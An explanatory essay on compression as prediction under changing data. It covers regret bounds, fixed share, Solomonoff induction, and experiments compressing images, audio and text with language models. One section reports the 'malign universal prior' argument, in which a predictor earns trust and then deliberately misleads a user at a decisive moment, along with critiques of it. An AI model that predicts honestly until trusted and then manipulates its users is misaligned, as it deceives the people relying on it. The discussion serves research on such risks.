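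One good reply is that the objection applies to learning in general. The results on impossible adaptation cover any algorithm without test labels, whether or not it compresses anything, and a person who had only ever seen the training objects would also have reason to rely on colour. The objection therefore doesn't favour another training method over compression, but it does count against using code length on one source to measure intelligence, which Hutter defines as ability in a wide range of environments.

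Another reply is to make the training distribution broad enough to contain the later data. If legal contracts make up a share $w$ of the training text, the density ratio of contracts to training text is at most $1/w$, provided that the same context has the same distribution of continuations in both. This guarantee is weak. If the share is 1% and the average excess is 0.01 bits per character, the excess on contracts could be as high as 1 bit per character, which is about the entropy of English. If models do better than this on rare kinds of text, it must be because what they learn from other text also applies there.

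*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) tries to measure how much of this reusable knowledge a dataset offers. It defines epiplexity as the amount of structure, as opposed to randomness, that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Images with shuffled pixels have high entropy, but a model learns nothing from them. Qiu and colleagues measured epiplexity by the length of the trained network under their own coding scheme, and found the most in text, less in images and very little in random or endlessly repeating strings. This may help explain why training on text is so widely useful. The paper reports that epiplexity correlates with performance on data unlike the training data, but warns that it does not guarantee such performance on any specific task. The rule in the colour example is learnable structure too, and it fails when the data change.

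Some direct evidence also suggests that better average prediction carries over to other datasets. For GPT-2 models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, Lotfi and colleagues estimated the quantity that their token-level bound limits and compared it with the models' published results on other datasets. The correlation was 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity, a measure of log loss. But the models are a few sizes of one family, all trained on the same text, so almost any ability that grows with size would correlate strongly. The result shows that lower log loss went along with better performance on the datasets OpenAI chose, but it doesn't show what would happen on data where a common cue reverses.

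A model can also keep learning after the shift. If each true label arrives after the prediction, an online version of the colour model would soon adapt to the reversal, and its code length would approach 0.469 bits per label. Some predictors have guarantees of this kind without any assumption about the source. If the labels never arrive, or arrive too late to use, the only way to find the code length on the new source is to collect labelled data from it and measure.

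## Solomonoff induction and other predictors that assume no distribution

A more ambitious reply to the objection is to treat all the data, past and future, as one sequence rather than as samples from two distributions. The goal is then a predictor that comes close to the best member of a comparison class on every possible sequence, including those whose source changes partway through. Guarantees for such predictors limit the regret, which is the extra code length compared with that best member. They assume that the predictor is given each outcome before it makes the next prediction.

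### Coins and switches

The simplest comparison class contains every coin with a fixed bias. The online rule from the first section, which adds one to the count of each symbol, has a regret of at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits on any sequence of $n$ zeros and ones. For 10,000 symbols that is 13.3 bits, and the rule reaches this limit when all the symbols are the same. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule adds only one half to each count. After $k$ ones in $n$ symbols, it gives another one a probability of

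$$\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1},$$

and its regret never exceeds $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits, or 7.6 bits for 10,000 symbols.

The factor is one half because a frequency measured over $n$ flips is uncertain by roughly $1/\sqrt n$. The data can therefore distinguish only about $\sqrt n$ different coins, and naming one of them takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits.

This limit holds even if an opponent picks the sequence, but low regret is useful only if the class contains a good predictor. An opponent can pick a sequence that every fixed coin predicts badly. On 010101…, for example, the best fixed coin needs one bit per symbol, so the rule needs slightly more, even though the pattern is obvious.

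A similar guarantee exists for any list of predictors. Give each predictor $q_i$ a weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and use the weighted average of their probabilities for the whole sequence $x$. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the short proof. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every $i$ and every $x$

$$-\log_2\sum_j w_j\,q_j(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 q_i(x)+\log_2\frac1{w_i}.$$

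A predictor with a weight of 1/8 can therefore beat the mixture by at most three bits, however long the sequence is.

A mixture that gives the colour rule and the shape rule from the previous section a weight of one half each needs at most one bit more than the better rule over the whole sequence. If colour reverses after 10,000 labels, the colour rule's code is by then about 1,826 bits shorter, so the shape rule's weight has shrunk to around $2^{-1826}$. After the reversal, the shape rule gains an average of 3.43 bits per label on the colour rule, so it needs about 530 labels to catch up. If the reversal came after a million labels, the delay would be a hundred times as long.

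Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, published in 1998, shortens this delay. After each outcome, the method scales each predictor's weight as usual by the probability the predictor gave that outcome. It then moves a small share $\alpha$ of each predictor's weight to the others. With $\alpha$ at 1/1,000, the shape rule's weight never drops below about a thousandth, so the rule is at most about 10 bits behind and can recover in about three labels.

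Fixed share is itself a mixture, over all possible schedules for switching from one predictor to another. With $N$ predictors, its regret against any schedule with $k$ switches in $n$ steps is therefore at most

$$\log_2 N+k\log_2\frac{N-1}{\alpha}+(n-1-k)\log_2\frac1{1-\alpha}.$$

These terms are the bits needed to encode the choice of the first predictor, each switch, and each step without a switch. In the colour example, with 10,000 labels before the reversal and 10,000 after it, they add up to 40 bits.

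| Predictor | Average bits for 20,000 labels |
|---|---|
| Colour rule throughout | 41,835 |
| Shape rule throughout | 9,380 |
| Ordinary mixture | at most 9,381 |
| Fixed share, $\alpha$ = 1/1,000 | at most 7,594 |
| Colour, then shape from the exact moment of the reversal | 7,554 |

Fixed share needed no advance information about whether or when a shift would occur, but its accuracy still depends on the rules on its list. If the labels came to depend on texture instead, neither rule would help, and fixed share would do about as badly as they do.

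### Every program as a competitor

One way to avoid leaving out the right predictor is to include every predictor a computer can run. This requires a measure of program length called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a fixed universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, as do the first million digits of π, but most strings of a million bits have a complexity of about a million. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, contrast this with a code based on a fair coin, which uses a million bits even for the zeros because it ignores patterns in individual strings.

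In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction. Feed a universal machine $U$ with coin flips as its program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with $x$. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, writes this probability as

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, except programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Solomonoff induction then gives the next symbol $b$ a probability of $M(xb)/M(x)$. It keeps every program that fits the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

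The main bound takes only a line to prove. Suppose that some program of length $L$ prints an endless sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ This program contributes $2^{-L}$ to $M$ for every opening stretch of the sequence, so $M$ is at least that large, and

$$-\log_2 M(x_1\ldots x_n)\le L\quad\text{for every } n.$$

The left side is the total log loss of all the predictions up to step $n$. If a program can print the sequence, this total is at most the length of the shortest such program, plus a constant if that length is measured on a different machine. Each time $M$ gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, the total grows by at least one bit. On a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, $M$ can therefore do this at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence is infinite. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the probability that $M$ gives to wrong symbols at step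 $t$ is below $1/t$ for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

Random data need one more idea. Let $\mu$ be a source whose probabilities a program can compute, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program. $M$ contains $\mu$ with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the mixture bound limits the expected extra code length to about $K(\mu)$ bits. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for binary data this also limits the errors in the probabilities themselves:

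$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum is at most 347. The prediction is then off by 0.1 or more at about 35,000 steps at most, on average, even though the sequence is infinite.

Vitányi and Li add that the ratio between the two predictions approaches 1 with probability one. In their example, a sequence alternates between the digits of π and random digits. In the long run, $M$ gives each random digit a probability of 1/10 and each correct digit of π a probability close to 1.

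Solomonoff induction doesn't require independent draws or a source that stays the same. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's theorem as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The sequence's length and complexity both matter when the rule that generates it changes.

### A new rule at step one million

Suppose that a sequence follows rule A for a million steps and rule B from then on. One program can print all of it. The program contains rule A, the date of the change, and whatever it takes to turn A into B. A number up to a million has 20 binary digits, so, apart from a small constant,

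$$K(\text{sequence})\le K(A)+20+K(B\mid A),$$

where $K(B\mid A)$ is the length of the shortest program for B that can use A for free. (The program must also mark where the date ends, which takes about nine more bits in Vitányi and Li's standard code.) Solomonoff induction therefore pays at most about 20 bits for the date plus the length of the new rule given the old. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts the number of errors on a deterministic sequence at the order of its complexity, so a short amendment means few additional errors.

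This answers the objection when the change is short to describe. "Colour now means the opposite" is a very short amendment, so Solomonoff induction would soon learn it, while the frozen colour model would keep losing 3.43 bits on every label. If B has nothing to do with A and takes 10,000 bits to write down, the predictor may lose 10,000 bits while it learns B. If unrelated rules replace each other every hundred steps, and each takes more than a hundred bits to describe, the bound exceeds the length of the data and gives no useful guarantee.

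The bits needed to specify when the rule changes tend to be added at a single prediction. After a million steps of rule A, almost all the weight is on programs that continue with A. Programs that break off at exactly this point have a combined share of very roughly one in a million, so the first surprising symbol takes about 20 bits to encode. $M$ gives a somewhat higher probability to a change at step 1,000,000 than at most steps nearby, because a program can write "ten to the sixth" in fewer bits than a number like 837,462.

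### A limit on the total

A predictor can stay well within its loss bound and still make an error that is disastrous for its user. If it gives odds of a million to one against a change at step 1,000,001 and the change happens, it loses about twenty bits. That hardly matters in the compression of a large file, but it matters a great deal to someone who staked everything on that prediction. The theorem limits the total loss but doesn't determine when the losses occur. Log loss also doesn't measure harm, since a wrong forecast of rain and a wrong forecast of a bridge collapse receive the same loss if the probabilities were the same.

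The theorem also requires feedback. The programs "colour forever" and "colour until today" have made identical predictions so far, so their relative weight depends entirely on their lengths until new labels distinguish them.

Real systems can only approximate the mixture. Training a network to minimize log loss on sequences from many sources pushes its predictions towards the mixture of those sources. The trained network can then adapt to a new sequence through its context, with its weights fixed. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of the guarantee still holds if the network's total log loss exceeds that of the exact mixture by $\eta$ bits on average.

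Averaged over the training sources, the additional squared error is at most $\eta\ln 2$. For a particular source with weight $w$, though, it can be of the order of $\eta/w$, a bound that Li and Teng prove is essentially tight. Their construction uses an opening stretch that is rare in the mixture, with probability $q$, but certain under one source. After this stretch, the altered predictor treats each of the next $\eta/q$ outcomes as a fair coin toss. If $q$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is 0.01 bits, it can do this for 10,000 predictions in a row and still be almost perfect on average.

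Li and Teng also cover a change in the mix of sources. If no source becomes more than $C$ times as common as in training, the average excess error is of the order of $\log C+C\eta$. Here $C$ corresponds to the density ratio in the previous section, and the remedy is similar. Giving a rare but important family of tasks a share $\lambda$ of the training data makes the guarantee for that family depend on $\lambda$, however rare the family was before. An exact universal mixture would handle rare sources with a modest increase in error, but a close approximation is not guaranteed to do so.

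### When the shortest program predicts well

Solomonoff induction uses all programs to predict, while a compressed file is a single description. Using only the shortest program can give worse predictions, as Vitányi and Li show with a coin. Suppose the chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence makes the first value twice as likely as the second. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average, 4/9.

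They then prove that the difference usually fades. If $x$ is a long opening stretch of a sequence typical of a computable source, the most probable continuation $y$ is the one that adds least to the length of the shortest program for $x$. Vitányi and Li (1997) call compression "almost always the best strategy" for Solomonoff-style prediction in the abstract of an earlier version, *On Prediction by Data Compression*.

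The "almost always" in this result refers to the source's own probabilities, so it excludes sequences that are untypical of the source. The equation also holds only up to a constant number of bits. Vitányi and Li therefore recommend comparing long continuations, because a constant of five or ten bits can be larger than the whole difference when only the next bit is compared. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, found that a predictor based only on the shortest program converges on deterministic sequences, though some of its probabilities may converge slowly. Its code lengths are extremely close to those of $M$, but with random sources only $M$ is sure to converge to the right probabilities.

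#### Sutskever's argument

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever used Kolmogorov complexity to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with other tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports on the talk, and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* includes a transcript. Sutskever begins with learning from labelled examples, which comes with a guarantee if the training and test distributions are the same. Learning from unlabelled data seems to offer no guarantee, because the system optimises one objective, such as predicting text, while its user cares about another.

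Sutskever's answer is to compress two datasets together. Let $X$ be the unlabelled data and $Y$ the data for the task. A good enough compressor will need no more bits for both together than for the two separately, and any saving comes from structure they share. The ideal is $K(Y\mid X)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $Y$ with access to $X$. No computable compressor can beat it by more than the length of the compressor's own code. A learner that reached this ideal would have no regret, in Sutskever's sense, because no other learner could have got more help from $X$. Current methods cannot condition on a huge dataset directly, but he adds that compressing $X$ and $Y$ as one file is about as good. He regards training a neural network as a small-scale version of the search for the shortest program.

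Sutskever says that $X$ may be useless, for example if it is pure noise. Low regret then means only that there was nothing to gain from $X$. The same holds under a distribution shift. If $Y$ comes from a source unrelated to $X$, then $K(Y\mid X)$ is about as large as $K(Y)$, and the theory does not guarantee any transfer.

Old data can do almost no harm to the ideal compressor, because a program with access to $X$ can ignore it. For 1,000 labels after the colour reversal, the ideal compressor would need at most about 469 bits plus a short description of the new rule, while the frozen colour model needs about 3,900 bits. But the ideal compressor chooses its program after seeing all of $Y$, including the labels, and someone who has to predict the labels beforehand cannot do this. The comparison between a trained network and the shortest program is also an analogy, and no theorem shows how close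 the two are.

### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the programming language, which here means the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. A constant of 1,000 bits would make little difference to a gigabyte of text, but it can determine every prediction in the first few steps after the rule generating the data changes.

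Solomonoff induction's predictions depend on the machine used to measure program length, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates with a row of ten zeros. In an ordinary language such as Python, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". But a machine can be designed on which the second program is shorter, and Solomonoff induction on that machine will predict a one next. The theory gives no reason to reject this machine. Defenders reply that the predictions of all such machines converge as data accumulate. This is true with probability one for data from any computable source, but it doesn't help someone who has to act after ten zeros decide which prediction to use.

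The dependence on a language also weakens the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) rejects the common argument that Solomonoff's theorem justifies this principle by showing that a predictor favouring sequences with short descriptions finds the truth. The paper uses a theorem that describes the same predictors without mentioning simplicity, as mixtures over all sources that a program can at least approximate. These predictors converge because the mixture includes the true source, and any mixture of the same sources with positive weights would also converge.

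The apparent preference for simplicity then seems to be an assumption that the data come from a computable process, and the theorem shows that the method works if this assumption is true. As with the bounds for short rules in the previous section, the proof works equally well if the hypotheses are listed in arbitrary order. Because the weights add up to 1, most hypotheses in an infinite list must have small weights, but these need not be the ones that people find complicated.

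### No program can do it

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no algorithm computes $M$. An argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963 shows why no computable substitute can have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, such as a neural network with its training procedure, there is a program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. Compressing this output with the predictor takes at least one bit per symbol, however long the output runs. Yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor's code, and another predictor that contained the program would predict every symbol.

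This sequence is an adversarial input because it is regular, yet the predictor it targets can't predict it. Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that no computable predictor can do as well as every other computable predictor. The construction fails against $M$ only because the program generating the sequence would have to compute $M$'s predictions, which no program can do.

The usual response to the incomputability of $M$ is to approximate it, for instance by searching for programs for a limited time. But every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. The proof that predictions from different machines eventually converge then no longer applies, and the two approximations' predictions may continue to differ however much data both receive. Neth's dilemma is that defenders cannot use convergence to play down the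 choice of machine while also using approximation to play down incomputability.

Guarantees that cover fewer predictors may be more useful in practice. A mixture of two rules, or of a few hundred models as in a record-setting compressor, cannot match every program, but a computer can run it, and regret bounds for mixtures and fixed share can apply to it in full.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

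The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that someone could deliberately manipulate the universal prior, another name for $M$. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Solomonoff's weights ignore running time, so a very short program may simulate a whole universe from its first moment. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Xu guesses that a program might need 16 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read off one cell as output, but considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

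Suppose the inhabitants discover how simple their universe is and realise that what they write in certain cells affects the predictions of anyone who uses $M$. They could simulate other universes, find a user about to make an important decision, and write that user's data into the cells. Their program would predict correctly until the user trusted it. When the decision came, the inhabitants would write different data, chosen to make the user do what they want.

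Xu argues that an honest program isn't necessarily shorter than a manipulating one, because the manipulating program needs no extra instruction to deceive. The deception follows from the aims of the inhabitants, who evolve when the program runs. An honest program has to include the laws of our universe and the location of the particular camera or keyboard whose data the user wants to predict, which could take many bits. The inhabitants can work out a likely location by concentrating on users who matter to them. By Xu's rough figures, ignoring users with other reference machines improves their odds by a factor of a million to a billion, and ignoring unimportant decisions improves them by a further factor of 1,000, which together are worth 30 to 40 bits.

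The bound on total loss does not rule this out. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter proposes a computable version of the method, limited to programs of a certain length and running time, and relies on its error bound to keep the predictions sensible. Another replies that a manipulating program can also predict very well on average and make false predictions only when they matter. The reply is correct on this point, because the program loses its weight only once the true outcome arrives, and by then the user has acted.

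Whether such programs would dominate is much less clear. Christiano defends the argument in an exchange about *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, where a critic objects that the inhabitants can't find out which of their cells, if any, the program reads, so they can't guess better than chance, however intelligent they are. Christiano answers that they can ignore all the output rules beyond their control and influence many of the others at once, for example by writing the same message in huge structures and in high-energy collisions. He also argues that a rule that happens to read one camera on Earth is very specific, and probably less likely than some rule that a determined civilisation could exploit.

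Other critics question whether the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control it with much less computing power than its users need. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* discusses this objection, and a reply there points out that algorithms for the same problem commonly differ enormously in efficiency. Xu also considers whether civilisations with opposite aims would cancel each other out, and answers that a single simple universe might outweigh the rest.

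*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who now finds no obvious flaw in the logic but still sees many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enormous computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must care about what happens in universes they can never visit. Decisive moments must also be rare, so each one that passes without interference is evidence against the manipulators. The writer guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and that any machine we could build would use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply.

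## Compressing data of a kind the model was not trained on

Researchers have measured the code lengths that trained models achieve on data from outside their training. They have tested text models on pictures and sound, and models of one collection of images on another. Some of the codes are shorter than those produced by programs built for the data, and others are more than twice as long as the original file.

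### Pictures and speech through a text model

"Language Modeling Is Compression" (Delétang et al., 2023, revised 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia and computer code, to compress a gigabyte of photographs and a gigabyte of speech without changing its weights.

Delétang and colleagues cut the photographs, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel. They took the speech from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, and reduced it from 16 bits per sample to 8. Every patch or sound clip was 2,048 bytes long, and the model compressed each one independently. Chinchilla accepts only text, so they halved each byte's value to turn it into one of the 128 ASCII characters and stored the lost bit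 separately, without compressing it.

The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original, not counting the models' weights. PNG is a standard format for lossless images, FLAC is the standard for lossless sound, and LZMA2 is 7zip's general-purpose method. All three could use the whole file instead of 2,048 bytes at a time.

| Compressor | Wikipedia (enwik9) | Image patches | Speech | Random bytes |
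|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| Transformer trained on enwik8, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Transformer trained on enwik8, 0.8 million parameters | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 | 200.1 |

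The largest Chinchilla model beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for this model, both 4.6 points lower than in its results table, and doesn't explain the difference, but the model beats both formats on either pair of figures. However, PNG and FLAC were not hard to beat on these files. LZMA2, which isn't designed for images or sound, also did slightly better than both. PNG and FLAC probably work better on other kinds of files than on tiny greyscale patches and 8-bit sound.

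The advantage disappears once the compressed size includes the model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the total for the largest model is about 14,000% of the original size on both kinds of data. This model saves 10.5 percentage points over PNG, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of image patches to offset its 140 gigabytes of weights. Even the one-billion-parameter model has a total of 225% on speech, and would have to compress about 33 gigabytes of speech to match FLAC.

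The small Transformers in the last two rows fail in the way the KL divergence formula allows. They were trained only on Wikipedia, which they compress better than LZMA2 does. On speech, the larger one uses about 18 bits for each 8-bit sample, so its output is more than twice the size of the original file. It also compresses Wikipedia better than the smaller one does, but compresses everything else worse.

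### Adaptation within the context

Chinchilla's weights stay fixed during the test, so Delétang and colleagues attribute its results on images and speech to in-context learning, in which the model adjusts its predictions to the text so far. If a model was trained on many kinds of text, its training data contained many local regularities, and it compresses a new string well if it can quickly identify which of them the string follows. In a row of pixels, for example, the next value is usually close to the last few.

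They checked this by measuring the compression rate at different sequence lengths, averaged over 100 sequences of each type. Most rates fell quickly as the sequences got longer, so the model was learning statistics of the data as it read. This fits the account of a trained network as an approximate mixture of sources that shifts towards whichever source explains the sequence. It does not prove that training on language in particular gave the model this ability, since gzip also improves as it reads more.

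The column for random bytes suggests that a model must also stop predicting familiar patterns before it can learn an unfamiliar one from its context. No model can compress random bytes, so the excess over 100% measures how much a model's unjustified confidence enlarges the file. The largest Chinchilla model adds less than 1%, while the small Transformers trained on enwik8 double the file's size, evidently because they keep predicting the patterns they learned in training.

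### How foreign the data were

Delétang and colleagues did not search Chinchilla's training text for images or sound. They relied on a published description of the training data, and call it "possible (but unlikely)" that some websites had encoded such files as text. Any such files would probably have helped very little, because web pages that embed a picture as text normally embed a compressed file, which looks almost random and does not resemble a row of brightness values. Ordinary text that contains slowly changing sequences, such as tables of measurements and computer logs, is a more plausible source of help, because its local statistics may be closer to those of images and sound.

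The preparation of the data matters more. Delétang and colleagues dropped the lower half of every 16-bit sample, which removed most of the fine, noisy detail that makes real sound files hard to compress. They also stored one of the remaining eight bits uncompressed, which was a handicap for the model. Its result of 21.0% on speech means 1.68 bits per sample, including the uncompressed bit. The model therefore needed only about 0.7 bits for the other seven, which suggests that the reduced recordings were very easy to predict.

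Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) restored that detail in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*. They used the same method with Llama-2-7B, a text model from Meta, to compress a thousand short chunks from each of a dozen collections of recordings. They also trained Transformers of about 90 million parameters on audio. The table gives some of the compressed sizes as percentages of the original, again excluding the model weights.

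| Recordings | Bits per sample | FLAC | Llama-2-7B | Transformer trained on sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 8 | 105 | 56 | 48 |
| Beethoven piano sonatas | 8 | 59 | 75 | 13 |
| LibriSpeech | 16 | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| Bird calls | 16 | 43 | 57 | 40 |
| Commercial music | 16 | 57 | 79 | 54 |
| Commercial music | 24 | 61 | 93 | 68 |

The text model beat FLAC only on the spoken digits, a file that FLAC enlarged. On LibriSpeech, the corpus of the original experiment, it lost when the samples had their full 16 bits. It also lost on 8-bit piano music, so bit depth cannot be the only reason. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama, because each chunk has only 1,024 samples, which gives the model little data to adapt to, and Llama-2-7B is much smaller than the largest Chinchilla model. But the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla had comfortably beaten FLAC on 8-bit speech, compressing it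 to 23.6% of its original size. The claim that text models outdo specialised audio compressors therefore seems to hold for some simplified recordings, but not for audio in the form people usually store it.

Even the Transformer trained on sound compresses 24-bit audio less well than FLAC does. Long and colleagues suggest that much of the information in the lowest bits is inaudible noise, for which FLAC's simple code may be nearly optimal. A better model can save a smaller fraction of a file's size when more of the file is noise.

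Recent work on image compression has moved away from feeding pixels to a text model as if they were characters. *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a significant gap between what such models learn from text and what image compression needs. *LUMI* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the gap. A language model reads tokens, and a brightness of 137 may be one token for one model and several for another. Writing the pixels out in a line also hides which colour channel a number belongs to and which pixels lie above one another.

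Tian and colleagues keep the language model frozen and train small components around it. One converts each pixel's intensity and colour channel into the model's internal format, another adds the pixel's row and column, and a third turns the model's output into probabilities for the 256 possible values. They report competitive compression on natural, medical and satellite images using LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. Du and colleagues add visual information to the model's input and report better results than traditional and learned image compressors. Both findings suggest that computation learned from text is useful for images, but they don't show that a text model can compress images well by itself, because both systems also learned from images.

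Text can also differ from what a model was trained on. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used Qwen3 models to compress news articles written after the models' release and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely invented language. The 14-billion-parameter model compressed the news to 0.60 bits per byte and the novel to 1.87. Some of that gap is due to the novel itself, since the conventional compressor zstd also needed more bits per byte for it, 3.25 against 2.47. But the model's code was 76% shorter than zstd's for the news and only 42% shorter for the novel. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters shortened the code for the news by a quarter and the code for the novel by 11%. The novel dates from 1939 and could well have been in the training text, so these figures may overstate how well the model compresses unfamiliar text of this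 kind.

### Small models and a missing kind of data

Chinchilla is too large to be useful for compressing a gigabyte of data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) asked whether much smaller models could compress data well, counting their weights as part of the compressed size, and whether they could also compress a kind of data left out of training.

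The study used seven training sets of 165 gigabytes each. Three contained only text, only images or only sound, and the other four combined two or three of these in equal parts. The models read raw bytes without a tokenizer, and their weights took up between 0.8 and 40 megabytes. The test files, one gigabyte of each kind, came from sources not used in training. For text, the models trained on Wikipedia, books, patents and scientific papers and were tested on Reddit posts. For images, they trained on ImageNet photographs and were tested on portraits of celebrities. For sound, they trained on volunteers' voice recordings and were tested on LibriSpeech at its full 16 bits.

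The best frozen models coped well with these changes of source:

| Test data | Best small Transformer, weights included | nncp, learning as it reads | Best conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 48.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% (FLAC) |
| Portraits | 28.5% | 28.1% | 26.0% (JPEG-XL) |
| Reddit posts | 21.7% | 20.4% | 28.6% (LZMA2) |

The abstract lists JPEG-XL, a recent image format, among the programs the Transformers beat, but JPEG-XL is ahead in the detailed results. The Transformers did beat PNG, at 42.6%. They are also extremely slow, and the one for speech took three and a half days to compress a gigabyte that FLAC compressed in less than three minutes.

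The models failed to beat the standard compressors on any kind of data missing from their training. Models trained on a mixture compressed each kind in it well, but each kind did almost nothing to improve compression of the others. For example, a model trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed Reddit posts better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus the same amount of images or sound. However, the largest models trained only on ImageNet got worse at compressing the portraits as training went on, and mixing in text and sound prevented this.

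Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues see a qualitative difference here between small models and very large ones, since Chinchilla did transfer from text to images and speech. Counting the small models' weights in the compressed size adds at most 4 percentage points, so the weights don't explain their weaker results. But Chinchilla's training text was also more varied and included computer code, and its speech test used 8-bit samples. Llama-2-7B compresses 16-bit speech less well than FLAC does, so some of the apparent difference between small and large models may come from Chinchilla's easier test. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues also note that other model sizes, architectures or datasets could behave differently.

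The nncp column is a useful control because nncp learns only from the file it compresses, so it has no earlier training data for the file to differ from. Averaged over the three files, nncp compressed slightly better, to 33.1%, against 34.9% for the best frozen model trained on all three kinds of data, using 165 gigabytes of related examples.

### House numbers in fewer bits than photographs

If a model gives short codes to familiar data, a long code should suggest that an input is unfamiliar. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using a model's probabilities this way to check inputs before another system acts on them. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this check can fail badly.

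They trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, the small photographs of animals and vehicles used in the first section's table, and tested it on SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. Images in both sets are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each has 3,072 colour values. The scores below are in bits per colour value, and Glow's are upper limits on the code length.

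| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | new house numbers | 2.057 |

The model was not trained on house numbers, but it gave images of them codes about 3,300 bits shorter per image than those for new photographs of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same effect, as did models trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs shorter codes than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the shortest codes of all, at 0.589 bits.

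Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so their pixel values lie in the middle of the range the model learned. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts the effect whatever the weights are. It also predicts that making any picture greyer should shorten its code, and the codes did get shorter when they tried it.

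Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave a more general account, using the same split of code length into entropy and KL divergence as in the section on changing data. If $P$ is the source of the photographs, $Q$ the source of the house numbers and $M$ the model, the house numbers get shorter codes whenever

$$H(Q)+D(Q\,\|\,M)<H(P)+D(P\,\|\,M).$$

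House numbers can take fewer bits than photographs even if $M$ fits the photographs perfectly, provided the house numbers have low enough entropy. Glow's scores are consistent with this explanation. The model trained on house numbers encodes them at 2.057 bits per colour value, so their entropy is at most that. The KL divergence of the model trained on photographs is therefore at least 0.332 bits per colour value, or about 1,020 bits per image. Despite this excess, the house numbers were simple enough to take fewer bits than the photographs.

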